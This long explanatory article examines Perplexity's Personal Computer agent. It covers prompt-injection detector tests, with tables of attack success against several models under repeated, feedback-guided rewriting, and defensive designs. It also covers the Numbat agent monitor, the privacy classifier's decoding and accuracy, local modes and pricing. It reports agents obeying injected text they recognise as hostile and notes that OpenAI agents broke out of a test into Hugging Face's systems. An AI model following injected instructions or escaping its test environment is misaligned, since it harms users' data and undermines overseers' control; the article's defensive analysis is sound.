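Chen and colleagues trained two small detectors on these pairs, one for text and one for screenshots. On web pages in their original code, the text detector reached an F1 score of 98.3 out of 100 and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. On the same pages in simpler text formats, which many agents use, it scored about 93 and wrongly flagged 6% to 7%. The screenshot detector did about as well as the text detector did on the simpler formats. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model in the test, scored between 91 and 92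 on text and wrongly flagged about 14% of clean pages, at a far higher cost.

Those scores measure how well a detector recognises existing attacks, but a determined attacker can keep rewriting the text until it works. The researchers simulated this on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each and feedback from the agent after every failure.

| Model running the agent | Original attack succeeds | Succeeds within 64 attempts | Same, where the goal is to change something |
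|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with the new detector | 1.4% | 84.2% | 66.7% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the original hostile pages, so it is a good filter against attacks that people copy from one website to another. But it lowered the persistent attacker's success rate by only about nine percentage points. It also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

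An attacker can make sixty-four attempts on their own account, where the victim won't notice them. Zenity refined its invitation this way, on accounts it controlled, until it worked reliably, so a real victim would have received it only once. The experiment probably overstates the danger in one respect, because text tuned to one task may fail when the victim asks for something slightly different.

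In this test, the choice of model mattered more than the detector. Sonnet 5 without the detector resisted attacks far better than Flash-Lite with it, and attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded about twice as often as on Sonnet 5. When Perplexity changes the default model, as it did in May by moving to GPT-5.5, a user's agent could therefore become easier or harder to mislead without any sign of this on the screen.

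Models can also follow hostile instructions that they are able to recognise as attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a hostile instruction during a task, the same model had identified that instruction as an attack in a separate test. Users can't take a good result as a sign that nothing went wrong, because the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the detector.

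Perplexity ran these tests itself, but the results are unflattering enough to be credible. The tests cover web pages, including pages that show emails and shared documents, but not PDFs on a Mac or text in a Mac application. Perplexity has not said whether the new detectors check what Personal Computer reads in those PDFs and applications. The detectors are separate from Perplexity's classifier for personal data, which the next section covers.

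### Rules that don't depend on a model

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule out any kind of attack, and that even a small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. Li and colleagues agree that no single defence is enough. They recommend detectors, models that prioritise the user's instructions, and limits on what the agent can do if both fail. These limits should include ordinary code that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model produces. Comet's file block works this way, as does a setting that requires the user's approval before the agent sends an email.

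A more ambitious method, which Li and colleagues illustrate with a research system called CaMeL, uses two models. One writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other reads the outside text but can't add steps to the plan. For the invoices, the plan would be to read the folder, look up the prices and make a table. A vendor's page could still supply a false price, but it couldn't make the agent send an email, because the plan doesn't include that step.

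This works well when the request determines the steps, but badly for the to-do list in Notes, where the agent has to read the list before it can plan the steps. Li and colleagues call the problem unsolved for agents that accept any request. Their paper doesn't list the fixed rules that apply in Computer, so a user can't tell from it which actions are impossible and which are only unlikely.

### Numbat, for companies

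In July 2026 Perplexity released Numbat, an open-source program that monitors agents on company machines. Open Source For You reports that it runs on macOS, Linux and Windows and converts the activity of different coding agents into a common format. A security team can then see what the agents did, even when its engineers use several competing products.

Numbat addresses a different danger from BrowseSafe. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), it is meant mainly for trusted agents that go too far in pursuit of a goal, as OpenAI's did in July when they broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It could still catch some effects of a prompt injection, since an agent that starts reading password files looks suspicious whatever the cause.

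Numbat can also block some actions before they happen, but all its included rules only monitor, according to a summary of the project's documentation on Elektrine. A company has to turn on blocking for each rule, and blocking works only where the agent's software lets Numbat step in before an action. According to the same summary, nobody has independently tested the tool.

According to an announcement reproduced by traeai, Perplexity uses Numbat on its own systems and sends Numbat's records to Computer, which looks for suspicious behaviour and proposes new rules. Those records may include text the monitored agents have read, so an attacker could try to influence Computer through them. Numbat offers little to someone with one Mac at home, and its published descriptions concern coding agents without mentioning Personal Computer.

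### Is it safer than OpenClaw?

Srinivas was describing Computer when he told Goldman about the safer design. Personal Computer restored much of the local access he had criticised. The cloud sandbox still protects against some, but not all, of the things that can go wrong on a machine running OpenClaw.

| What goes wrong | Does the cloud sandbox contain it? |
|---|---|
| A program the agent wrote tries to delete every file | Yes, if the program runs in the sandbox |
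| An add-on contains malicious code | Only if it runs in the sandbox; a connector program on the Mac runs outside it |
| Hostile text leads the agent to misuse a connected folder | No |
| Hostile text leads the agent to act in a logged-in account | No |
| Someone takes a temporary token out of the sandbox | Not fully; Astarabadi's token worked elsewhere until Perplexity revoked it |

OpenClaw's record supports part of Perplexity's case. Li and colleagues cite two documented vulnerabilities from 2026, one of which let an attacker run code on the user's machine after a single click, without involving the model. They also note that OpenClaw's plugins run with the same privileges as its core program, so one bad plugin can do a lot of harm. Perplexity is a competitor, but the vulnerabilities are in public records. Perplexity can also correct a fault for all its users at once, whereas OpenClaw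 users must install the update and keep their settings safe themselves. However, a fault in a central service can expose every customer.

There is no good evidence that Personal Computer is safer than OpenClaw against prompt injection. Both products give a language model private data and outside text in the same stream, and nobody has published a test of the two on the same attacks. Perplexity's detector and approval prompts should stop many simple attempts, but its own research shows that a patient attacker can get past a detector. The accounts and files a user connects probably matter more than the choice of product. An attack on OpenClaw running on a spare Mac mini with no personal accounts could do less damage than one on Personal Computer with access to the user's main mailbox and Documents folder.

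## What leaves the Mac, and what can now stay on it

The folders and accounts a user connects also determine how much data Perplexity receives in ordinary use. In the May release, Personal Computer opened files and operated applications on the Mac, but models on remote servers made most of the decisions about what to do. Those models could work only with the text and images sent to them.

### Where the work happened in May

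Perplexity used its cloud sandbox for planning and heavier tasks "to preserve compute and resources", according to MacTech. Neither MacTech nor MacRumors specifies how demanding a task had to be before it left the Mac.

For the invoice job, the cloud orchestrator needed at least the vendors' names, the products and the prices. If a cloud model also read the invoices, it needed their full text, including any bank details and contact names. Any invoice the agent never opened probably stayed on the Mac.

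Before September, the AI processing in Personal Computer was "primarily cloud-based", according to MacStories' *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs*. A user who wanted to keep Perplexity from seeing a contract in May had to keep it out of the connected folders and out of any window the agent might read. Some readers took "local agent" to mean that the data stayed local too, and C# Corner's *Perplexity AI Launches “Personal Computer”* incorrectly said that "sensitive data analysis happens on your desk", using the part of Apple's chips designed for AI calculations.

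### What Perplexity may do with the data

Perplexity's terms differ most between its individual plans and Enterprise, so upgrading from Pro to Max doesn't change the default on using your data for training.

| | Free, Pro and Max | Enterprise Pro and Enterprise Max |
|---|---|---|
| Training Perplexity's models | Allowed by default; the user can opt out | Never |
| Uploaded files | No period given in the data-collection terms | Seven days |
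| Conversations | No period given in the data-collection terms | Kept until the customer requests deletion, or for a period an eligible administrator sets |
| Outside model makers | The terms describe no equivalent protection | Agreements forbid them to keep the data or train on it |

The opt-out is a switch called "AI data retention" in the account preferences. The name is misleading, because turning the switch off doesn't stop Perplexity from keeping data. Perplexity may still process the data to run and improve its products or to meet legal requirements. The company says the switch affects only training data it collects afterwards, and that it can't remove what it has already collected for training.

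According to Perplexity's *Data retention and privacy for Enterprise organizations and users*, the seven-day retention limit for Enterprise covers files attached to a conversation but not the conversation itself. If the agent quotes an attached invoice in its answer, the quotation remains after the attached copy is deleted. The rule also predates many of Personal Computer's features, and it isn't clear whether a file the agent opens in a connected folder counts as an attachment. Organisations with at least 50 Enterprise Pro seats or one Enterprise Max seat can set their own retention period and force deletion at any time.

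A company that drops from Enterprise to an individual plan comes under the individual terms, where training is on by default. A late payment doesn't move a company to those terms.

Perplexity's description of its training practices doesn't quite match these terms. Nuñez (2026), in *Your files stay put*, reports that a spokesperson said the company was "not using it for post training" anywhere in the world. Post-training is the later stage of development, when a company adjusts how an existing model behaves. Both statements could be true if Perplexity used the data for some other kind of training, such as improving search, which its terms also mention. The spokesperson promised Nuñez more detail about individual accounts. Because the written terms allow more than the spokesperson described, an individual subscriber who objects to training has good reason to turn the switch off.

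### Hybrid Compute, step by step

In June, Perplexity announced a system that divides work between the cloud and the user's machine. The Decoder's *Perplexity announces hybrid AI system that decides what runs locally* reported that the company introduced it with the chipmaker Intel and planned to add it to Personal Computer from July. The system reached the Mac on 1 September as Hybrid Compute, for Pro and Max subscribers and for Enterprise customers who opt in.

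A task the user types on the Mac goes through these steps:

1. A detector on the Mac, which Perplexity calls the Privacy Gate, checks the request before the app sends it.
2. A cloud orchestrator divides the task into parts. The user selects this model, and Perplexity selects the other cloud models that help it.
3. Cloud sub-agents do the web research and the hardest reasoning. A sub-agent on the Mac, using a local model, handles private files and actions on the device.
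4. The Privacy Gate checks anything that is about to leave the Mac, including the output of tools.
5. Computer combines the parts into a single result.

MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026), which reproduces Perplexity's fact sheet, adds that the gate also checks memory and logs. These are easy to overlook, but an error log can contain the name of the file that caused the error, and a name like "Dismissal letter, J. Okafor.docx" reveals private information even if nobody opens the file.

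When the gate finds sensitive details, it can run the step on the Mac, mask the details, refuse the action, or ask the user, according to Cult of Mac's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud*. It treats passwords and other credentials, payment card numbers and government ID numbers most strictly. Other accounts seem to disagree because they describe different responses. MacStories describes an alert that asks the user what to do, while Hall, in *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*, quotes a passage from Perplexity's website saying that the app replaces names, addresses and account numbers with stand-ins and restores them when the answer comes back.

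Suppose the user asks for a polite payment reminder to Ana Ruiz about account 55-2071. The cloud model might receive a request for a reminder to "Person 1" about "Account 1", and the Mac would put the real details into the finished letter. This works because the wording of a reminder doesn't depend on the name. It works less well when the model needs the real detail, since it can't, for example, calculate the shipping cost to "Address 1".

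According to The Decoder, Perplexity announced in June that financial documents and health information would stay local. But in the released version, the user can let the cloud model see flagged data, so what stays on the Mac depends partly on how carefully people read the alerts.

### Where the results come together

The local sub-agent has to send the cloud orchestrator something, even if only a notice that its step is finished. How much it sends matters more than where the file is stored. Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, told Nuñez that a delegated step runs entirely on the Mac and that "none of those tokens go to the cloud". His statement covers the text the local model reads and writes while it works, but leaves open what the finished result contains.

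The last step of the invoice task, comparing the prices, could run on the Mac or in the cloud. In the first case, the cloud would send the three public prices to the Mac, where the local model would compare them with the private ones. The vendors' names would still have to leave the Mac, because the prices can't be looked up without them, but the amounts the customer paid would not. In the second case, the Mac would send the invoice figures to a stronger cloud model, which would make the table. A price of $14 per seat contains no name, address or account number, so the gate might not flag it. Perplexity has not explained how Computer chooses between the two.

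Perplexity's demonstrations used the more private arrangement. In one, a lawyer updated a brief from privileged case files on the Mac while a cloud agent collected public case law. Perplexity said only anonymised legal questions left the Mac. In another, an agent spent about 40 minutes updating a private equity firm's financial model and slides without human input. The MacStories writer who watched these prepared demonstrations had not yet tried the feature.

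Enterprise administrators can set one sensitivity policy for the whole organisation and see a full record of what leaves each device. Before the work begins, individual users can review the files Computer plans to keep on the Mac and add any it has missed, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*. They can also see how much memory and processing power the local model is using, but these figures don't show what the app has sent.

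Staff also said the app limits the agent with Seatbelt, a sandboxing system built into macOS. Seatbelt stops any local step that tries to exceed its permissions, and the app then asks the user. Perplexity doesn't offer a setting to turn these checks off, though Staff told Nuñez he wouldn't be surprised if some users eventually got one.

### The local models and the Mac they need

Hybrid Compute runs only on Macs with Apple silicon, the processors Apple designs itself. It requires macOS 15, whereas the May release worked with macOS 14. For most people, memory will be the stricter requirement. The minimum is 24 GB, and Perplexity recommends 32 GB. Macs with 8 GB or 16 GB can't run it, according to Hall. Perplexity's fact sheet states that "no new hardware is required", which is true only for people who already own a Mac with enough memory.

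At launch, users could choose among three models:

- Gemma E4B, a small model from Google
- Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba
- a version of the same Qwen model that Perplexity has trained further, which is the one it recommends

The name 35B-A3B means the model has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Using few parameters at a time makes the model faster, but the Mac still has to hold all of them in memory. If the app stores each parameter in 4 bits, a common way to shrink a model, they take up 17.5 GB. That is too much for a 16 GB Mac, and it leaves 6.5 GB on a 24 GB Mac for macOS and other apps.

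Hall quotes Perplexity's website as offering a different model, PPLX Qwen 3.8 27B. The Mac model is more likely Qwen3.6, which is listed by the fact sheet, Engadget and Cult of Mac, as well as by MacStories in its October report on the fully local mode. Perplexity uses a Qwen 3.8 27B model on NVIDIA hardware, which may explain the mix-up.

VentureBeat asked whether customers had objected to a Chinese model having access to their machines. Perplexity staff answered that the data never leaves the computer and that the company can examine the model itself, because its weights are public. Keeping the data on the computer addresses the fear that text might reach a server in China. But the model could still have learned to behave badly in rare circumstances, which is hard to detect by examining the weights. A company worried about this can select Gemma instead.

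### A request typed on an iPhone

Users can start a hybrid task on an iPhone or iPad, and the Mac will carry out the private steps if it is on and running Perplexity. But the request begins on the phone, and the Privacy Gate is on the Mac. Staff described the detector as part of the Mac app, and the launch reports don't mention one on the iPhone. Hall quotes Perplexity's website as saying that the detector reads each task "on the Mac before it is sent" and that Computer "starts each task in the cloud". Both can be true of a request typed on the Mac, but one typed on the phone most likely reaches the cloud before the Mac.

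The wording of a request therefore affects how much leaves the Mac. If someone types "check whether the clinic overcharged Anna Weber for her biopsy on 3 March", the cloud model receives a name, a date and a medical procedure before the Mac has done anything. Keeping the bill on the Mac then protects little besides the amount. "Check the newest bill in my Medical folder" would do the same job and reveal much less.

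A detector on the Mac also can't check Gmail messages that Computer searches through a connector, because they go from Google to Perplexity's servers without passing through the Mac. When the agent opens an email in Apple's Mail application instead, the text starts on the Mac, so the gate can check it before it leaves.

### How the detector labels a sentence

The Privacy Gate relies on a classifier that Perplexity has published for anyone to download. The model's page, *pplx-pii-masking* (PII stands for personally identifiable information), gives the model's size as about 600 million parameters. The model labels every token in a passage and doesn't write text.

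It looks for nine kinds of information: people's names, account numbers, private web addresses, dates, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, other personal information, and secrets. Each kind has four labels, which mark the beginning, the inside and the end of a phrase, or a single token that is a whole phrase. One more label marks tokens outside any such phrase, for a total of 37 labels.

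The model uses context from both directions, so later words can affect the label of an earlier one. "Jordan" is probably a person in "Jordan called about the invoice" and a country in "Jordan borders Iraq", but the first word alone isn't enough to tell which.

The simplest way to use the model would be to take the most probable label for each token. That can produce nonsense, such as the end of a name that never began. Constrained Viterbi decoding avoids this by considering the sequence as a whole and allowing only combinations that make sense. It chooses the permitted sequence of labels y₁ to yₙ with the highest total score:

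```
score(y1 ... yn) = s1(y1) + s2(y2) + ... + sn(yn)
                 + b(y1,y2) + ... + b(yn-1,yn)
```

Here s₁(y₁) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives label y₁ for the first token, and so on. The term b is an adjustment for moving from one label to the next, and a forbidden move has a score of minus infinity. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if permitted moves have no adjustment, the best sequence is the permitted one whose label probabilities have the largest product.

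In this example, each word of the sentence "Pay Ana Ruiz" is one token. The probabilities below are invented, the adjustments for permitted moves are zero, and only the labels for names are included.

| Label | Pay | Ana | Ruiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Beginning of a name | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Inside a name | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| End of a name | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
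| Single-word name | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Choosing the most probable label for each word gives "outside", "single-word name" and "end of a name". "Ruiz" would then end a name that had no beginning. A program that discarded the unmatched ending would mask "Ana" and send "Ruiz" to the cloud.

The decoder rules that sequence out and compares the permitted ones. Labelling "Ana" as the beginning of a name and "Ruiz" as the end gives 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.80, or about 0.314. Labelling "Ana" as a single-word name and "Ruiz" as outside gives 0.98 × 0.50 × 0.10, or 0.049. Labelling both as single-word names gives 0.039. The first score is the highest, so the app masks the full name.

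With 37 labels, even a ten-token sentence has several quadrillion possible label sequences. The Viterbi method avoids trying them all by keeping only the best sequence ending in each label at each token. It therefore compares at most 37 × 37, or 1,369, label transitions per token.

OpenAI's own detector, Privacy Filter, uses the same kind of decoding. The most obvious difference is how much text each model can process at a time. Perplexity's model takes up to 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, while OpenAI gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for its model. Perplexity's app therefore has to split a long contract into pieces, and the model may not have access to a clue on page 2 when it labels a name on page 30.

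The model also scores each passage's overall sensitivity from 0 to 1. The score could help with text that is private as a whole but contains no single revealing detail, though the model's page doesn't define what counts as sensitive.

### How much it misses

The Mac needs a version of the classifier small enough to leave room for everything else. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking-MLX* describes a 779 MB version that stores most of its parameters in 8 bits each. Perplexity tested this version and the full-size server version on 13,479 documents and scored both character by character. Recall is the share of personal information that the model finds, and precision is the share of the text it flags that is personal information.

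| Result on 13,479 documents | Server version | Mac version |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, by character | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Precision, by character | 41.1% | 41.0% |
| F1 score, by character | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| F1 score, exact phrases only | 47.0 | 47.0 |

Shrinking the model barely worsened its results. Perplexity also tried 4 bits, but found that the classifier stopped working properly. The results are modest. The classifier missed about a quarter of the characters it should have found, and nearly three-fifths of the characters it flagged were not personal information according to the test's labels. The last row counts a phrase only if the model found exactly where it began and ended, so masking only "Ana" in "Ana Ruiz" would not count.

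The same model scored 95.0 on another collection, the 47,728 documents in the ai4privacy validation set. That is 42 points higher, so a single score is a poor guide to how well the detector will do on a particular person's files. Perplexity doesn't describe the documents in the harder test, so it's unclear which collection is more like a folder of invoices. The tested version dates from 8 June, and the Mac app may have used a newer one by September.

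If the classifier missed whole names and numbers at the same rate as it missed characters in the harder test, it would overlook about 25 in every 100. Its chance of catching all ten in a document that contained ten would be about 5% (0.748¹⁰) if the misses were independent. They probably aren't, since a model that fails to recognise an unusual name once is likely to fail again, but the classifier could still easily miss something in a long document.

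These figures describe only the classifier, which is the last check before text goes to the cloud. Hybrid Compute also sends steps that involve private files to the local model, so a name the classifier misses leaves the Mac only if Computer tries to send the text containing it. Because the classifier can miss about a quarter of what it looks for, it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

### False alarms

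With a precision of 41%, the classifier would also hold back a lot of harmless text. Each false alarm either interrupts the user, replaces a useful detail with a stand-in, or moves work to a weaker model. People who are interrupted often could start approving requests without reading them, as with the agent's other permission prompts.

A good benchmark score doesn't settle this. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) points out that detectors that do well on such tests can still flag far too many ordinary conversations. The researchers therefore started with 100,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. For each detector and each category of information, they set the threshold so that no more than 0.1% of the conversations would produce a false alarm, then compared how much the detectors found. They tested their own detector against models from NVIDIA, Fastino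 and OpenAI, but not Perplexity's.

A similar test would be more useful to Mac users than the published figures, because it would show how much protection remains when false alarms are rare enough to tolerate. Even with that strict limit of 0.1% for each of nine categories, up to nine conversations in 1,000 could produce a false alarm.

### Secrets that contain no personal data

A lot of confidential information isn't personal. "We will bid 42 million and can go to 47" contains no name, address or account number, but it would be valuable to a competitor. One of the classifier's nine categories is called "secret", but in OpenAI's nearly identical set of labels, that category covers things like passwords and API keys, not bidding limits.

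Perplexity advertises Hybrid Compute for this kind of material, such as management's financial projections, deal documents and advertisements a client hasn't released yet. The labels for names and numbers won't help much here, so the protection has to come from Computer giving the whole file to the local model, from the overall sensitivity score, or from the user marking the file as private during the review.

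Text can also reveal a secret after the app has removed every name. A lawyer's question about whether "a ventilator maker can end an exclusive supply contract after a recall" contains no names, but if only one ventilator maker has had a recall that year, anyone in the industry could identify the client. In a hybrid task, the agent's searches run in the cloud, and together they can reveal private details in the same way. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) tests this risk by having an agent work for simulated users with invented profiles while other models try to infer personal details from its tool calls.

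A user with a sensitive file can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the whole task, including the planning, on the Mac. Hybrid Compute can't do that because its orchestrator always runs in the cloud.

### Fully local mode

On 20 October Perplexity released a mode that runs both the model and the agent program on the Mac. Planning, reasoning and file processing happen there, and files go to the cloud only if the user approves, according to Hall. When users start the Mac app, they can choose whether a task begins in the cloud or on the Mac.

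*Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that the mode uses Qwen 3.6 or PPLX Pro, Perplexity's own version of Qwen. It is available to Pro, Max and Enterprise subscribers. Perplexity recommends at least 36 GB of memory, 4 GB more than for Hybrid Compute. One likely reason is that the local model now has to keep track of the whole task instead of one part of it, and longer text takes up more memory.

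| | May release | Hybrid Compute | Fully local mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the orchestrator runs | Cloud | Cloud | Mac |
| Which model reads private files | Mostly cloud models | Local model, unless the user allows otherwise | Local model, unless the user allows otherwise |
| Where a request typed on the Mac goes | Cloud | Cloud, after a check on the Mac | Stays on the Mac |
| Works offline | No | No | Yes, for local files and applications |
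| Recommended memory | No special requirement | 32 GB | 36 GB |

Without an internet connection, the agent can still work with local files and supported applications, including Notes, Messages, Mail and Numbers. It could read the invoices, add them up in a Numbers spreadsheet and draft an email about them, but it couldn't send the email or look up the vendors' current prices until the Mac was back online.

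Computer asks for permission before it browses the web or uses online services, both of which involve the cloud. It also asks before a cloud model takes over a step that is too hard for the local one. The amount of information that leaves the Mac can vary a lot. A search for Vendor 2's public price reveals that someone is interested in Vendor 2, while handing the comparison to a cloud model could reveal every invoice. A careful user would want the permission request to show the text that is about to leave, and would refuse if it showed only the name of the step.

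Local processing doesn't protect against prompt injection either. If text in an invoice causes the local model to email the folder to a stranger, Mail will send the message once the Mac is online. No published result shows how well PPLX Pro resists such text.

### What a smaller model gives up

Engadget asked Staff whether Perplexity had compared the output of Hybrid Compute with that of a fully cloud-based system. He gave no measurements but said a fully cloud-based result "is going to almost always be better". The admission is useful because he had reason to play down the difference. He added that some people don't need the strongest model and may care more about privacy or cost.

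The loss is probably larger in fully local mode than in Hybrid Compute. In a hybrid task, a leading cloud model still writes the plan, and the local model does only the private parts. In fully local mode, the small model also writes the plan, and a mistake in the plan affects every later step. The small model should still extract the date and total from an invoice nearly as well as a stronger one. A stronger model is more likely to pick out the relevant details in a harder task, such as working out why a vendor's charges have risen over two years when the contract has changed twice.

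How fast a local model runs depends on the Mac. It avoids the wait for a remote server, but Cult of Mac notes that a demanding model can run slowly and take up much of the computer's memory and processing power. That hardly matters on a Mac mini that does nothing else, but it might on a laptop that someone is using for a video call.

### Portable Computer on Windows and Linux

Perplexity released a local version of Computer for other machines before the Mac got one. Portable Computer came out in the last week of August on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small Linux desktop for AI work. It starts each task on the user's hardware, so it is much closer to the Mac's fully local mode than to Hybrid Compute. NVIDIA describes Portable Computer's model as a version of Qwen 3.8 27B with extra training for the purpose.

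At that point, NVIDIA listed as upcoming both support for Windows and for its GeForce RTX and RTX PRO graphics hardware, and a faster model based on its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The Windows version followed in September.

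## What it costs, how well it works, and the alternatives

Tasks that Portable Computer runs on the user's own hardware use no credits, according to the September notes copied by Releasebot. Perplexity doesn't mention credits in its November notes on the Mac's fully local mode. Cloud work normally uses credits, and someone who runs a lot of it through Personal Computer can spend more on them than on the subscription.

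### Plans and credits

A hundred credits cost $1. Ordinary searches use none, and the charge for a Computer task depends on how much processing it needs.

| Plan | Price | Computer use included |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 a month | No monthly credits in May; a weekly amount since 9 November |
| Max | $200 a month or $2,000 a year | 10,000 credits a month in spring and still in November |
| Enterprise Pro | About $40 per seat a month in June | 500 credits a month in September |
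| Enterprise Max | $325 per seat a month in April | 15,000 credits a month in April and September |

Perplexity's help page listed no monthly credits for Pro on 13 June, the date of the copy closest to the May release. Zieminski, who signs her newsletter as Karo (2026), warned that month that the plans and prices had already changed twice in 2026. The Max terms have been steadier. AiSeek's *Perplexity’s Teammates brings persistent work agents to its $200-a-month Max plan* (2026) reports the same $200 monthly price and 10,000 credits in November.

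The wider release on 7 May therefore gave Pro subscribers an agent for their Macs but no regular allowance of credits to run it. Perplexity gives new Pro subscribers a bonus once per account. The bonus was 4,000 credits in September and expires after 30 days. Anyone who had already spent it on cloud tasks had to buy credits for their first job on the Mac. On 9 November, Perplexity began including some Computer use each week for paying Pro subscribers, according to Zieminski.

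In September Perplexity also started charging Computer credits for Comet's browser control, which many subscribers thought they had already paid for. Cubbins (2026) reports the change in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* and says that Pro subscribers were angry about it.

After the first month, Max is a poor deal for anyone who wants only the credits. It costs $200 a month and includes 10,000 credits, but a Pro subscriber who bought the same number for $100 would pay $120 a month in total. The $80 difference goes towards Max's extra features, such as Teammates. In the first month, new Max subscribers also get 35,000 bonus credits, worth $350. Paying for a year at once lowers the price of Max to about $167 a month, but only for people who subscribe on the web.

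### How many tasks an allowance buys

Perplexity publishes typical costs for four sizes of task. The table below divides each allowance by those costs and rounds down to whole tasks.

| Size of task | Typical cost | Pro's one-time bonus (4,000 credits) | A month of Max (10,000 credits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, such as summarising an earnings call | $1 to $3.50 | 11 to 40 tasks | 28 to 100 tasks |
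| Complex, such as a report comparing competitors' prices | $3.50 to $9.50 | 4 to 11 | 10 to 28 |
| Heavy, such as a branded slide deck with financials | $8.75 to $22.75 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 11 |
| Mega, such as a dashboard with the data collected for it | $24 to $98 | 0 or 1 | 1 to 4 |

The invoice comparison is most like the competitor report, so it would probably cost between $3.50 and $9.50. Running it weekly would cost $15 to $41 a month. Before the weekly allowance arrived, a Pro subscriber would have paid $35 to $61 a month in total, including the subscription.

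These ranges are wide, and Perplexity's help page gives two different ones for a light task. The summary at the top lists 15 to 70 credits, while the table further down lists 100 to 350. A Max subscriber could run 666 light tasks a month at 15 credits each but only 28 at 350. The lower range may describe very short requests that the table leaves out.

Computer can be expensive to use. Karo went through 45,000 credits, which would cost $450 at the standard rate and equal a new Max subscriber's first monthly allowance plus the bonus. Two of her automations used far more credits than she had expected, and she had to buy extra. In November she gave Computer 5 out of 10 for cost predictability, the lowest mark on her scorecard, although by then it had plan previews and monthly caps.

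### Running out, and getting credits back

According to Perplexity's help page, when credits run out, Perplexity pauses active tasks and blocks new ones. Paused tasks resume automatically once the user buys more credits or the monthly allowance renews. But the same page also says that a task in progress can run to completion and leave the account with a negative balance, so users can't count on either outcome for a job with a deadline.

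Auto-refill prevents the pause by buying credits when the balance falls to 500 on Pro or 2,500 on Max. It is off by default, and the user sets a monthly limit for it. Max accounts also have a cap on all credit charges, which starts at $200 and can be raised to $5,000. A Max subscriber who keeps the default settings therefore pays at most $400 a month in total. For company accounts, Perplexity may invoice the organisation for its members' negative balances but never invoices the members, according to its *How credits work for enterprise organizations*.

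Unused monthly credits expire at the end of each billing cycle. Purchased credits expire after the owner has gone a year without using Computer, but Perplexity is again inconsistent about what happens to them after a cancellation. According to one passage on its help page, former subscribers can keep purchased credits for up to a year, but according to another, they lose them when the subscription ends, so it is safest to spend them before cancelling.

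Perplexity refunds credits when a task fails because of a fault on its side, such as a crashed tool or a network failure, but not when the task finishes with a bad result. Users who stop a task partway, even because it is going wrong, still pay for the credits it has used. If a $6.50 task produces a usable result four times out of five, each usable result costs about $8.13 on average, not counting the time spent spotting the bad ones.

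### The 16,000-query study

Perplexity's most quoted estimate of the work its agent saves comes from March, before Personal Computer was on sale, and concerns the cloud service, Computer. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks*, the company ran more than 16,000 queries in internal testing and measured the results against benchmarks used by organisations such as McKinsey, Harvard, MIT and Boston Consulting Group. From these it estimated that Computer had done 3.25 years of work in four weeks and saved about $1.6 million in labour.

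The hourly rate implied by the two totals depends on whether you count only working hours (2,080 a year, at 40 hours a week for 52 weeks) or every hour of the year (8,760).

| | If these are working years | If these are calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in 3.25 years | 6,760 | 28,470 |
| Labour cost per hour | $237 | $56 |
| Human time saved per query | 25 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Full-time staff needed to do it in four weeks | 42 | 178 |

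"Years of work" normally means working years, which makes the cost $237 an hour. That is high for office work, though a consultancy might bill a client that much. Counting every hour of a calendar year gives a more ordinary professional cost, but "3.25 years" would then understate the labour by a factor of about four, because nobody works 24 hours a day. The saving is $100 per query either way.

The bigger problem is the method, because an outside benchmark can give a typical time for a task like a market analysis but can't show how long this company's employees would have taken on these 16,000 requests, or whether they would have done them all. Many people ask an agent for things they would never have spent two hours on, and the company saves no wages when it gets a report that nobody would otherwise have written.

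Checking each answer for ten minutes would take 2,667 hours in total, or 39% of the 6,760 hours supposedly saved. The estimate also doesn't show that the answers were right. A company would learn more by giving similar jobs to two groups of employees, one with the agent and one without, and timing both until a manager accepted the work.

### A study with matched tasks

Researchers at Harvard and Perplexity later used a better design. They looked for people who had sent almost the same opening request to both Perplexity's search engine and Computer, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*. They measured how closely the requests matched using cosine similarity, which is 1 when a program represents two texts identically, and kept only pairs above 0.99. This produced 10,000 pairs from 8,357 people.

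Matching the tasks accounts for the possibility that people send easy questions to a search engine and hard jobs to an agent. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search engine. On the matched tasks, it cut the average completion time by 87%, from 269 minutes to 36. Using American wage statistics, the researchers estimated that it cut the cost by 94%. The cost fell further than the time, probably because they priced some of the agent's minutes below a human wage.

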